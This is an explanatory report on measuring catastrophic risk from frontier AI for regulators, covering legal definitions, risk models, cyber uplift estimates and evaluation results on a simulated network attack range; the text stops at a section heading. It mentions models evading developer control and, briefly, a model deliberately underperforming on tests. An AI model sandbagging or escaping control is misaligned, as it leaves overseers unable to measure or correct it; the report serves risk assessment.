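# Assessing catastrophic risk from advanced AI for regulation: measurement, expert agreement and prevention

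## What regulators are asked to measure

Catastrophic risk assessment for advanced AI estimates how likely the most capable AI systems are to cause very large harm, or to help someone cause it, and how bad that harm would be. The major developers began doing this voluntarily, on their own terms, and legislators have since required it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

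These laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California and New York count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations. The laws mostly leave open how a developer should measure risk, which first requires deciding what "risk" means.

### Hazard, capability and risk

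In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is the change in circumstances that releases it, and a consequence is what follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies these terms to AI. For a chemical or biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Risk combines likelihood, which is how probable the harm is, with severity, which is how bad it is. The EU AI Act defines risk the same way in *Article 3* (European Commission).

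*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the definitions of risk in two international documents. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it through the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, with good reason. Under the broader definition, a company could fill its risk register with threats to its own objectives, such as a delayed product launch, and a regulator would learn little about the danger to the public.

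Chin classes capabilities, meaning what a model can do, as hazards because they are dual-use. For example, the biological knowledge that would help an attacker also helps a medical researcher.

Estimating risk takes more than measuring a model's capability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose tests find that a model raises an untrained person's chance of producing a working pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The lower figure, the chance without AI, is the baseline, and the difference between the two is the model's uplift. If one such person tries each year, the model adds 0.009 successes a year, or about one in 110 years. If a hundred try each year, the same uplift adds 0.9 successes a year. Screening by companies that sell genetic material might stop nine in ten attempts, which would reduce the 0.9 to 0.09. A risk estimate also depends on how many people each success would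 make ill, which could be ten or ten million.

Even a complete calculation can obscure the catastrophic risk these laws address if it reports only an average. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give an expected toll of one death, but only the second is a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense. The useful quantity is therefore the probability that harm exceeds a stated threshold within a stated period and under stated conditions.

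### The kinds of harm

SB 53 covers three kinds of conduct by a model, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislators adopted this list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

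In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code always requires them to assess four risks: the same family of weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Chin's list of catastrophic risks adds environmental and geopolitical ones. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control appear on all of these lists, but the same labels cover different things, which matters for measurement.

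With biological and chemical weapons, a person intends the harm and the model assists, so assessors need to measure how much the assistance adds. In a cyberattack, a model can help a human attacker or carry out the attack itself. The two American statutes count a cyberattack only if it occurs without meaningful human oversight. They would seem to exclude an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal group directed each step and used a model as its technical adviser, whatever the damage. An assessor who reports one number for "cyber risk" would combine attacks with and without meaningful human oversight, even though legal coverage depends on that difference.

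Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. The American definitions fit the sudden form fairly well but fit a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems poorly, because both statutes require the harm to arise from a single incident.

Automated AI research differs from the other items because an AI system harms nobody by designing experiments or writing its successor's code. It matters because, if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, dangerous capabilities in biology, hacking or evading control may arrive sooner, and an assessment of today's models goes out of date faster. It is not among the three kinds of conduct in the American statutes or the four risks that CSET lists. It fits more naturally under another of the Code's terms, "systemic risk source",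 which means a factor that may give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. Treating it as a fifth catastrophe and adding its probability to the rest would count some of the same disasters twice.

### Competing definitions of catastrophe

The definitions also differ in how much harm they require. Both American statutes require more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The EU's legislators set no numerical threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gave examples of catastrophic harm that included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

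| Definition | People | Money | Other harm | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None | A single incident and one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Significant effect on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models; able to spread at scale |
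| MIT survey | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Collapse of democratic norms or privacy | Within five years |
| Chin | Several million deaths, as an example | No number | Severe disruption of the global social and political order | None |

California legislators lowered the threshold in SB 53 while the bill was under consideration. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that required more than 100 people, and a later committee analysis gives the figure as 50. New York also lowered its number. The RAISE Act as first passed used the term "critical harm" and required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The billion-dollar threshold did not change in either state.

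Smaller clauses also change what an assessor has to count. Both states exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). In effect, this sets a legal baseline, so information an attacker could have found in a library does not count against the model. New York's act also excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in share prices after an AI incident would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

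The statutes define severity with some precision but describe likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". This wording does not establish whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough.

### How the bar moves the probability

Probabilities of "catastrophe" from different sources may be answers to quite different questions. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Let H be the number of people harmed in an incident, and assume that large incidents become rarer according to a power law, a common simplification for disasters:

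P(H > x) = P(H > 50) × (50 / x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the large incidents thin out. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of harming more than 50 people. With α = 1, its chance of harming more than a million is 20,000 times smaller, or 0.0005%. With α = 0.5 the chance is about 141 times smaller, or 0.07%. The underlying danger has not changed in either calculation, only the bar. By the same formula, the legislators' step from 100 people down to 50 raises the probability by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, which is small by comparison. (Serious injuries count in the statutes and the million in the MIT survey refers to deaths, so the real gap is wider than this.)

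When a definition of catastrophe joins several outcomes with "or", its probability is at least as high as that of the most likely outcome. Suppose the probabilities over five years are 1% for a million deaths, 8% for $100 billion in damage and 5% for a collapse of democratic norms. The probability that at least one of them happens is 8% if the deaths and the political collapse occur only in futures that also contain the financial loss, 13.5% if the three are independent, and 14% if no two ever occur together. Someone who takes "a 14% chance of catastrophe" to mean a 14% chance of a million deaths has overestimated that probability fourteenfold.

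The MIT survey's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the number in SB 53, but its threshold for financial damage is only 100 times higher. Financial catastrophes are therefore much easier to reach, relative to lethal ones, under the survey's definition than under SB 53's. The experts also rated severity across ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. If each area independently had a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be 9.6%. These differences don't make the survey's headline result wrong (a chance of at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk), but that result is not the probability of mass death or of meeting SB 53's definition.

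A risk estimate also needs a stated period and stated conditions. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the rate is constant. The MIT survey asked experts for estimates under two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. Regulators often have to decide which mitigations to require, so a figure quoted without its scenario is hard for them to use.

### What "objective" can mean

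California's legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, and New York's asks for "objective disclosures" in nearly identical wording. Neither defines "objective", but a workable meaning is that others can repeat the procedure, the assessor is independent of the developer, the estimate includes its uncertainty, and someone can later score the estimate against what happened. The word can hardly mean free of judgement, since someone has to choose the scenarios, tests and thresholds.

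The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires model evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions obtain consistent results. The equivalent for a panel of experts is a repeatable procedure that uses the same questions and the same rule for combining answers, though a second panel may well arrive at a different number.

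Besides repeatability, the Code calls for internal validity (the result is accurate within the test setting) and external validity (the result is a fair proxy for what the model does outside that setting). Repeatability alone is not enough because a written virology quiz can yield the same score every time and still show little about whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

The glossary defines an "independent external" assessor as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify.

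Stating uncertainty means giving a range and the reasons for its width. "Between 0.1% and 5%, mainly because the number of likely attackers is unknown" is more useful to a regulator than "1%" because it shows what needs further research.

The glossary has no entry for scoring forecasts after the fact, although the technique is old. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event never happens, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.36. The average penalty over many forecasts separates careful forecasters from careless ones. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but forecasts of the steps that might lead to them can be scored. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code commits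 developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to give their assumptions and uncertainties. Anyone who holds those estimates can later check them against what happened.

### Events without a frequency

An insurer can estimate the rate of road accidents by dividing last year's crashes by the number of drivers, then check the estimate against the next year's claims. No AI catastrophe has killed a million people, and a count of zero provides little information about the rate. If no such catastrophe occurs in T years, a statistician who assumes a constant rate can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 3/T a year. Four years without such a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Lowering that limit to 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without one.

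The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the models in use in the fourth year will differ from those in the first. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the speed of this change. The Code's drafters responded with the precautionary principle, under which developers should consider extrapolations of current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks that the data do not yet allow them to assess completely.

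Regulators have to rely on four kinds of indirect evidence. A risk model sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and assigns a probability or quantity to each. Controlled tests measure what a model can do, or how much better people perform a task with its help than without it. Records of incidents and near misses (cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not) show which of the steps already occur outside the laboratory. These events are usually far smaller than a catastrophe, since a single death is enough for a serious incident under the AI Act. Expert judgement provides estimates of quantities for which nobody has data, preferably through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

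## Risk models: calculating the path from capability to harm

A risk model breaks a catastrophe down into steps that people can estimate one at a time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Regulators need the estimates to tell which of two safeguards would prevent more harm, and they need the scenarios because a number without one is usually only a test score. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk model, and they say most published estimates of AI risk stop there.

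### The precedent from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of disasters that had happened too rarely to calculate a frequency. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

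A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. For example, suppose a reactor core loses cooling only when the mains supply and the backup generator fail together. An AND gate joins the two failures, and their probabilities multiply. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of losing cooling would be 1 in 10,000. If either failure were enough, an OR gate would join them and the chance would be about 1 in 50.

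An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling then has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and if it fails, the containment building has a 1 in 10 chance of leaking. Multiplying these figures gives a frequency of once in a million years for the branch where the pipe breaks, the cooling fails and the building leaks.

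These multiplications depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The AND gate gives 1 in 10,000 only if the two failures are independent, but a flood could disable the mains supply and the generator together. If the chance of such a flood were 1 in 1,000, the real probability of losing both would be about eleven times the calculated one.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Reactor Safety Study for the Commission. The group endorsed fault trees and event trees as a method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. It could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Engineers could therefore still use the trees to find the combinations of failures that mattered most, but regulators had much less reason to rely on the study's overall probability of an accident.

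*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a numerical limit from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would accumulate a billion hours in about 33 years, so experience can eventually show that an estimate was badly wrong. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight hour, and the models in use change long before a comparable record could build up.

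Neural networks are also hard to divide into parts whose failure rates can be measured and combined, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. An engineer can do this for a power grid, which divides into generators, lines and breakers. The paper adds that an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees because they cannot infer a model's behaviour from its design. Until they can, risk assessment for AI has to rely more on estimated probabilities than risk assessment for a nuclear plant does.

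### Six steps from scenario to estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, designed a six-step method for estimating those probabilities and have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It rests on a simple product:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The researchers first choose scenarios. They sort possible attacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack), which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep combinations that were common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded defence network. They also look for scenarios in which AI would make an attacker more skilled, allow more attacks, or make a new kind of attack possible.

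Next, they build the chain of events. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because AI could draw in new criminals or speed up existing ones. They divide the attack into steps small enough for an expert to estimate, and leave out steps that help an attacker but are not essential. More detail makes each question easier to answer, but a detailed chain misses routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts who picture different mechanisms may also give estimates that do not fit together into any real attack.

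The third step sets the baseline, the level of harm without AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending the estimates to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he read the estimates critically, although he may still share the researchers' unintentional errors.

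The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities such as test scores that help estimate a part of the risk model nobody can observe directly. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because anyone can run them cheaply on each new AI model. They require benchmarks on which the best AI models score well below the maximum, since a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. They also rank the tasks by difficulty.

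In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift. The researchers present about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each, ask a question such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop the malware it needs?" The experts answer in two rounds with a discussion in between (a modified Delphi study). Their answers are used to draw a curve relating test score to probability. An assessor can then use a new model's score to find the estimated probability on the curve without convening another panel.

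The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Experts give a range for each quantity as well as a best guess. The simulation draws a random value from each range, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which gives the probability that annual damage exceeds a chosen amount. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which preserves any tendency of an expert to be pessimistic about several quantities at once.

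### A worked example

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, or 1,000 in total. To succeed, an attack must enter the network (probability 0.4), spread through it (0.25) and lock the files before anyone intervenes (0.2). Multiplying these gives a 0.02 probability of success. If each success costs the victim $5 million, the baseline harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year.

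Now suppose that AI attracts ten more groups and allows every group to attempt 25 attacks, for a total of 1,500. It also raises the first two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4 but leaves the third unchanged, so the chance of success becomes 0.04. The expected harm is 1,500 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $300 million a year, which is $200 million more than without AI.

The added harm is very sensitive to the success probability. If AI raised that probability only to 0.03, the added harm would be $125 million, and if AI raised it to 0.08, $500 million. Two experts who put the probability at 3% and 8% would therefore differ fourfold in their estimates of the added harm. The calculation shows that this probability is the number they should argue about or try to measure, though it can't show who is right.

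It can also help defenders decide where to focus. Total harm tripled because attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the success probability doubled, so the rise in success probability contributed more. Locking the files remains the least likely step, and a defence that halved its probability to 0.1 would reduce total harm to $150 million.

An expected harm of $300 million does not show how likely a catastrophe is. In the example, it consists of 60 successful attacks at $5 million each, all far below the billion dollars that the California and New York laws require from a single incident. To apply those laws, a regulator needs to know how harm varies between attacks, and especially how often it is extreme. The method is weak here because the ranges that experts give describe their uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues therefore expect their approach to underestimate total risk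 where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend separate models for such cases.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the SaferAI team and outside specialists, uses the method from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) to build nine risk models. The attackers in these models range from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state hackers (level 5) on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. The models measure only economic damage, so they give no probability of mass casualties, even for attacks on infrastructure.

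Each risk model uses one or both of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies paid outsiders to find. The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. They also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve every task.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated annual damage with the AI of October 2025, against the baseline |
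|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Phishing and password-stealing malware, to gain access to networks | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | 4 | Higher |
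| Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | 4 | Higher |
| State espionage | 5 | Lower |

The estimates rose in seven of the nine scenarios and were higher still for the hypothetical system. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly increased the chance of success or the damage per attack. The size of the increase did not clearly depend on the attacker's skill.

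These results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Even this scenario required 50 estimates per expert in each round, for ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked all the simulated uplift estimates for implausible values.

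In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies its terms. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times smaller. The human experts therefore estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

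The human panel's estimates were not necessarily more accurate. One panelist estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. But the tenfold gap between two groups that answered the same questions is a better guide to the uncertainty than the range within either group. The gap also means that the estimates for the other eight scenarios, which had no human panel, may well understate the risk.

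The two decreases in the table seem to come partly from the arithmetic. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 attackers and a range from 5 to 100. The researchers' formula for the mean, (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6, gives about 24. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 15 but narrows the range to between 10 and 20, the mean number of attackers falls to 15, even though the best guess rose by half.

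Another doubt is that neither benchmark tests an AI system's ability to deceive people, even though phishing showed the largest increase. The estimators had to infer that ability from performance on technical tasks, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and present the results as illustrations that other experts can correct.

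### Alternative designs

Murray and colleagues ask how much damage a particular kind of attack will cause. A regulator may instead want to know whether the overall danger is high enough that the law should require action. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to assess this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. These networks are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Murray and colleagues also combine their steps in a Bayesian network, but Jackson and colleagues include defences and other conditions that affect many attacks at once.

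An invented example shows how such a network uses new evidence. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that an AI model gives real help to phishing gangs. The chance that annual losses pass a stated limit is 30% if it does and 5% if it does not, so the overall chance is 10%. The assessors then run a test that detects real help 90% of the time but gives a positive result for 30% of models that provide no real help. A positive result raises the chance of real help from 20% to about 43%, and the chance of passing the limit from 10% to about 16%. If the regulator had decided in advance to order an audit when the chance of passing the limit reached 15%, a positive result would trigger one.

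The design becomes harder to use as the network grows, because each yes-or-no cause added to an event doubles the number of probabilities needed to describe it fully. An event with three such causes needs eight probabilities, and an event with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers adapting to a defence and defenders responding in turn.

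Wisakanto and colleagues focus more on completeness. Assessors use their framework, PRA for AI (named after "probabilistic risk assessment" in engineering), to examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten, and record the assumptions behind every choice.

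Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, since few people could defend the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.3% chance of an unprecedented event. They are less useful for judging safeguards. A measure that halved a risk from 0.8% to 0.4% would not change the assessment, because both figures fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%. Murray and colleagues also warn that the framework's breadth can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

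Even a systematic search finds only harms that someone can imagine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that a separate, independent team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly, and each round would add some events that no one had imagined before. The paper also argues that detailed stories should restrain exaggerated fears, because an implausible sequence of events is easier to dismiss than a vague threat.

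American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. Under a federal programme, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction all specified. This supports only half of the proposal, because insurers estimated what the attack would cost them if it happened, but not how likely it was. For AI catastrophes, the likelihood is at least as hard to estimate as the cost.

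### Where the calculation can fail

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, summarises a workshop where 22 experts discussed the strengths and weaknesses of these designs. Leading developers of the SaferAI method, the Bayesian-network proposal and PRA for AI co-wrote the paper, so it is unusually informative about what supporters of risk models concede.

Risk models omit any path to harm that nobody has identified, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. Modellers can add a "leak" term to account for unknown paths. If three known paths each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3%, and a leak of 2% raises it to about 4.9%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. Any value would have been a guess, and zero is the least cautious one.

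A lower bound on risk is more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. If the risk from the modelled scenarios alone exceeds a regulator's limit, the total risk does too, provided the estimates are sound. If it falls below the limit, the regulator still knows little about whether the AI system is safe. The workshop paper therefore describes such models as better suited to comparing safeguards than to assuring the public that a system is safe.

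Critics also object that modellers treat related quantities as independent. This is less of a problem for the steps within one attack, because Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and the product of those chances is exactly the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The objection is stronger for the other terms. For example, an AI system that makes attacks more likely to succeed should also attract more attackers, but the SaferAI models do not represent that connection.

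The worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI helps criminals little, and they make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.02 chance of success. In the other, it helps them a great deal, and they make 2,000 attempts, each with a 0.06 chance. The expected harm is $350 million. A modeller who used the same values but treated the number of attempts and the chance of success as independent would get a similar figure, $300 million. But the chance that harm exceeds $500 million, which matters most for catastrophic risk, would fall from 50% to 25%.

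Looking for shared causes that could move many estimates at once, as the flood did in the reactor example, is more practical than modelling every correlation. Five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten have 45, and somebody has to estimate the correlation for each pair. Flawed testing is one such shared cause. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performs below it, every estimate that depends on the scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other number in the risk model if they included it.

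The lack of validation data is a harder objection to answer, because the catastrophes in an AI risk model have not happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues reply that decision-makers need reasonable guidance under uncertainty more than perfect prediction, and that researchers can test parts of a model. For example, a controlled trial can test whether novices with AI complete one step of an attack as often as the experts predicted. A sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, shows which errors in the inputs would change the result, but a model can pass this test and still be wrong.

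Some forecasts from the nine cyber models can be checked directly. One model predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups at the middle skill level will each carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Seeing no increase would be strong evidence against the model, but seeing one would be weaker evidence for it, because defences and criminal methods will have changed in the meantime. Measuring the increase also gets harder with time, because the baseline is attacks carried out without any AI, and these are likely to become rare.

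The objection most like the Lewis group's criticism is that detailed models give false precision. A model with dozens of steps can be less reliable than one with three if most of its inputs are weakly supported guesses, even though it looks more rigorous. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and saw more promise in rough estimates, correct to within a factor of ten, that draw on several kinds of evidence.

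They also favoured running several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well before, and AI risk models have no such record. Agreement among AI risk models is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

Risk models that give different estimates of harm may still rank interventions in the same order. In the worked example, a defence that halves the success probability from 0.04 to 0.02 prevents $150 million of harm, and a police operation that reduces attempts from 1,500 to 1,200 prevents $60 million. If each successful attack actually costs $50 million, both figures are ten times too low, but the defence is still the better choice. The ranking would change if the police operation removed the groups that cause the most damage per attack,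 so a modeller who relies on the ranking has to check in particular whether the operation would do this.

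## Controlled tests of models and of the people who use them

Controlled tests provide many of the figures needed for risk models. Capability evaluations test an AI model by itself, while uplift trials compare people who work with an AI model to people who work without one.

### Setting up a capability evaluation

Testers have to choose a task, the tools the model may use, a computing budget, the number of trials and a scoring rule. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how much these choices matter. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In their main experiment, they tested six models on five benchmarks.

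A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for every model. They let the models run code on programming and mathematics tasks, but gave them no tools for questions on medicine and academic knowledge.

Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The limit for each run in the experiment was between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long for a model to handle, the model summarised the older part and continued. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two sets of rules, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

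After the model submitted an answer, the scaffold reported whether it was correct under one set of rules, and only that it had been saved under the other. Under both, the model could try again, and the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 points without it.

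Which figure is more realistic depends on the harm. An attacker who tries to break into a server usually finds out at once whether it worked, while a novice in a laboratory may not learn of a mistake for days. Counting the best answer can also overstate a model's performance. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a real user might have followed the worse one.

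### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. In the main tests, it can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Testers count the steps it completes and the runs in which it completes all 32.

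Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

Sources disagree on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range. AISI reports 3 completions in 10 runs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 in 10, citing OpenAI's system card, the document describing the developer's tests of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the latest results for the range, from July 2026, for two models that anyone can download and run.

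| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 at the full budget | Anterola and colleagues (steps), AISI (runs) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 5 at the full budget | Anterola and colleagues (steps), AISI (runs) |
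| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues (2), AISI (3) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | About April 2026 | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported | AISI |
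| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | About as many as Claude Opus 4.5 | None reported | AISI |

Individual runs can differ widely from the average. If three of Mythos Preview's first ten runs completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged only about 18. The reason a model stopped also can't be determined from a count of steps, and AISI could not tell whether the open models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

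On a different test, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports these results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. They do not show how many steps GPT-6 Astra would complete on AISI's range.

### What ten runs can show

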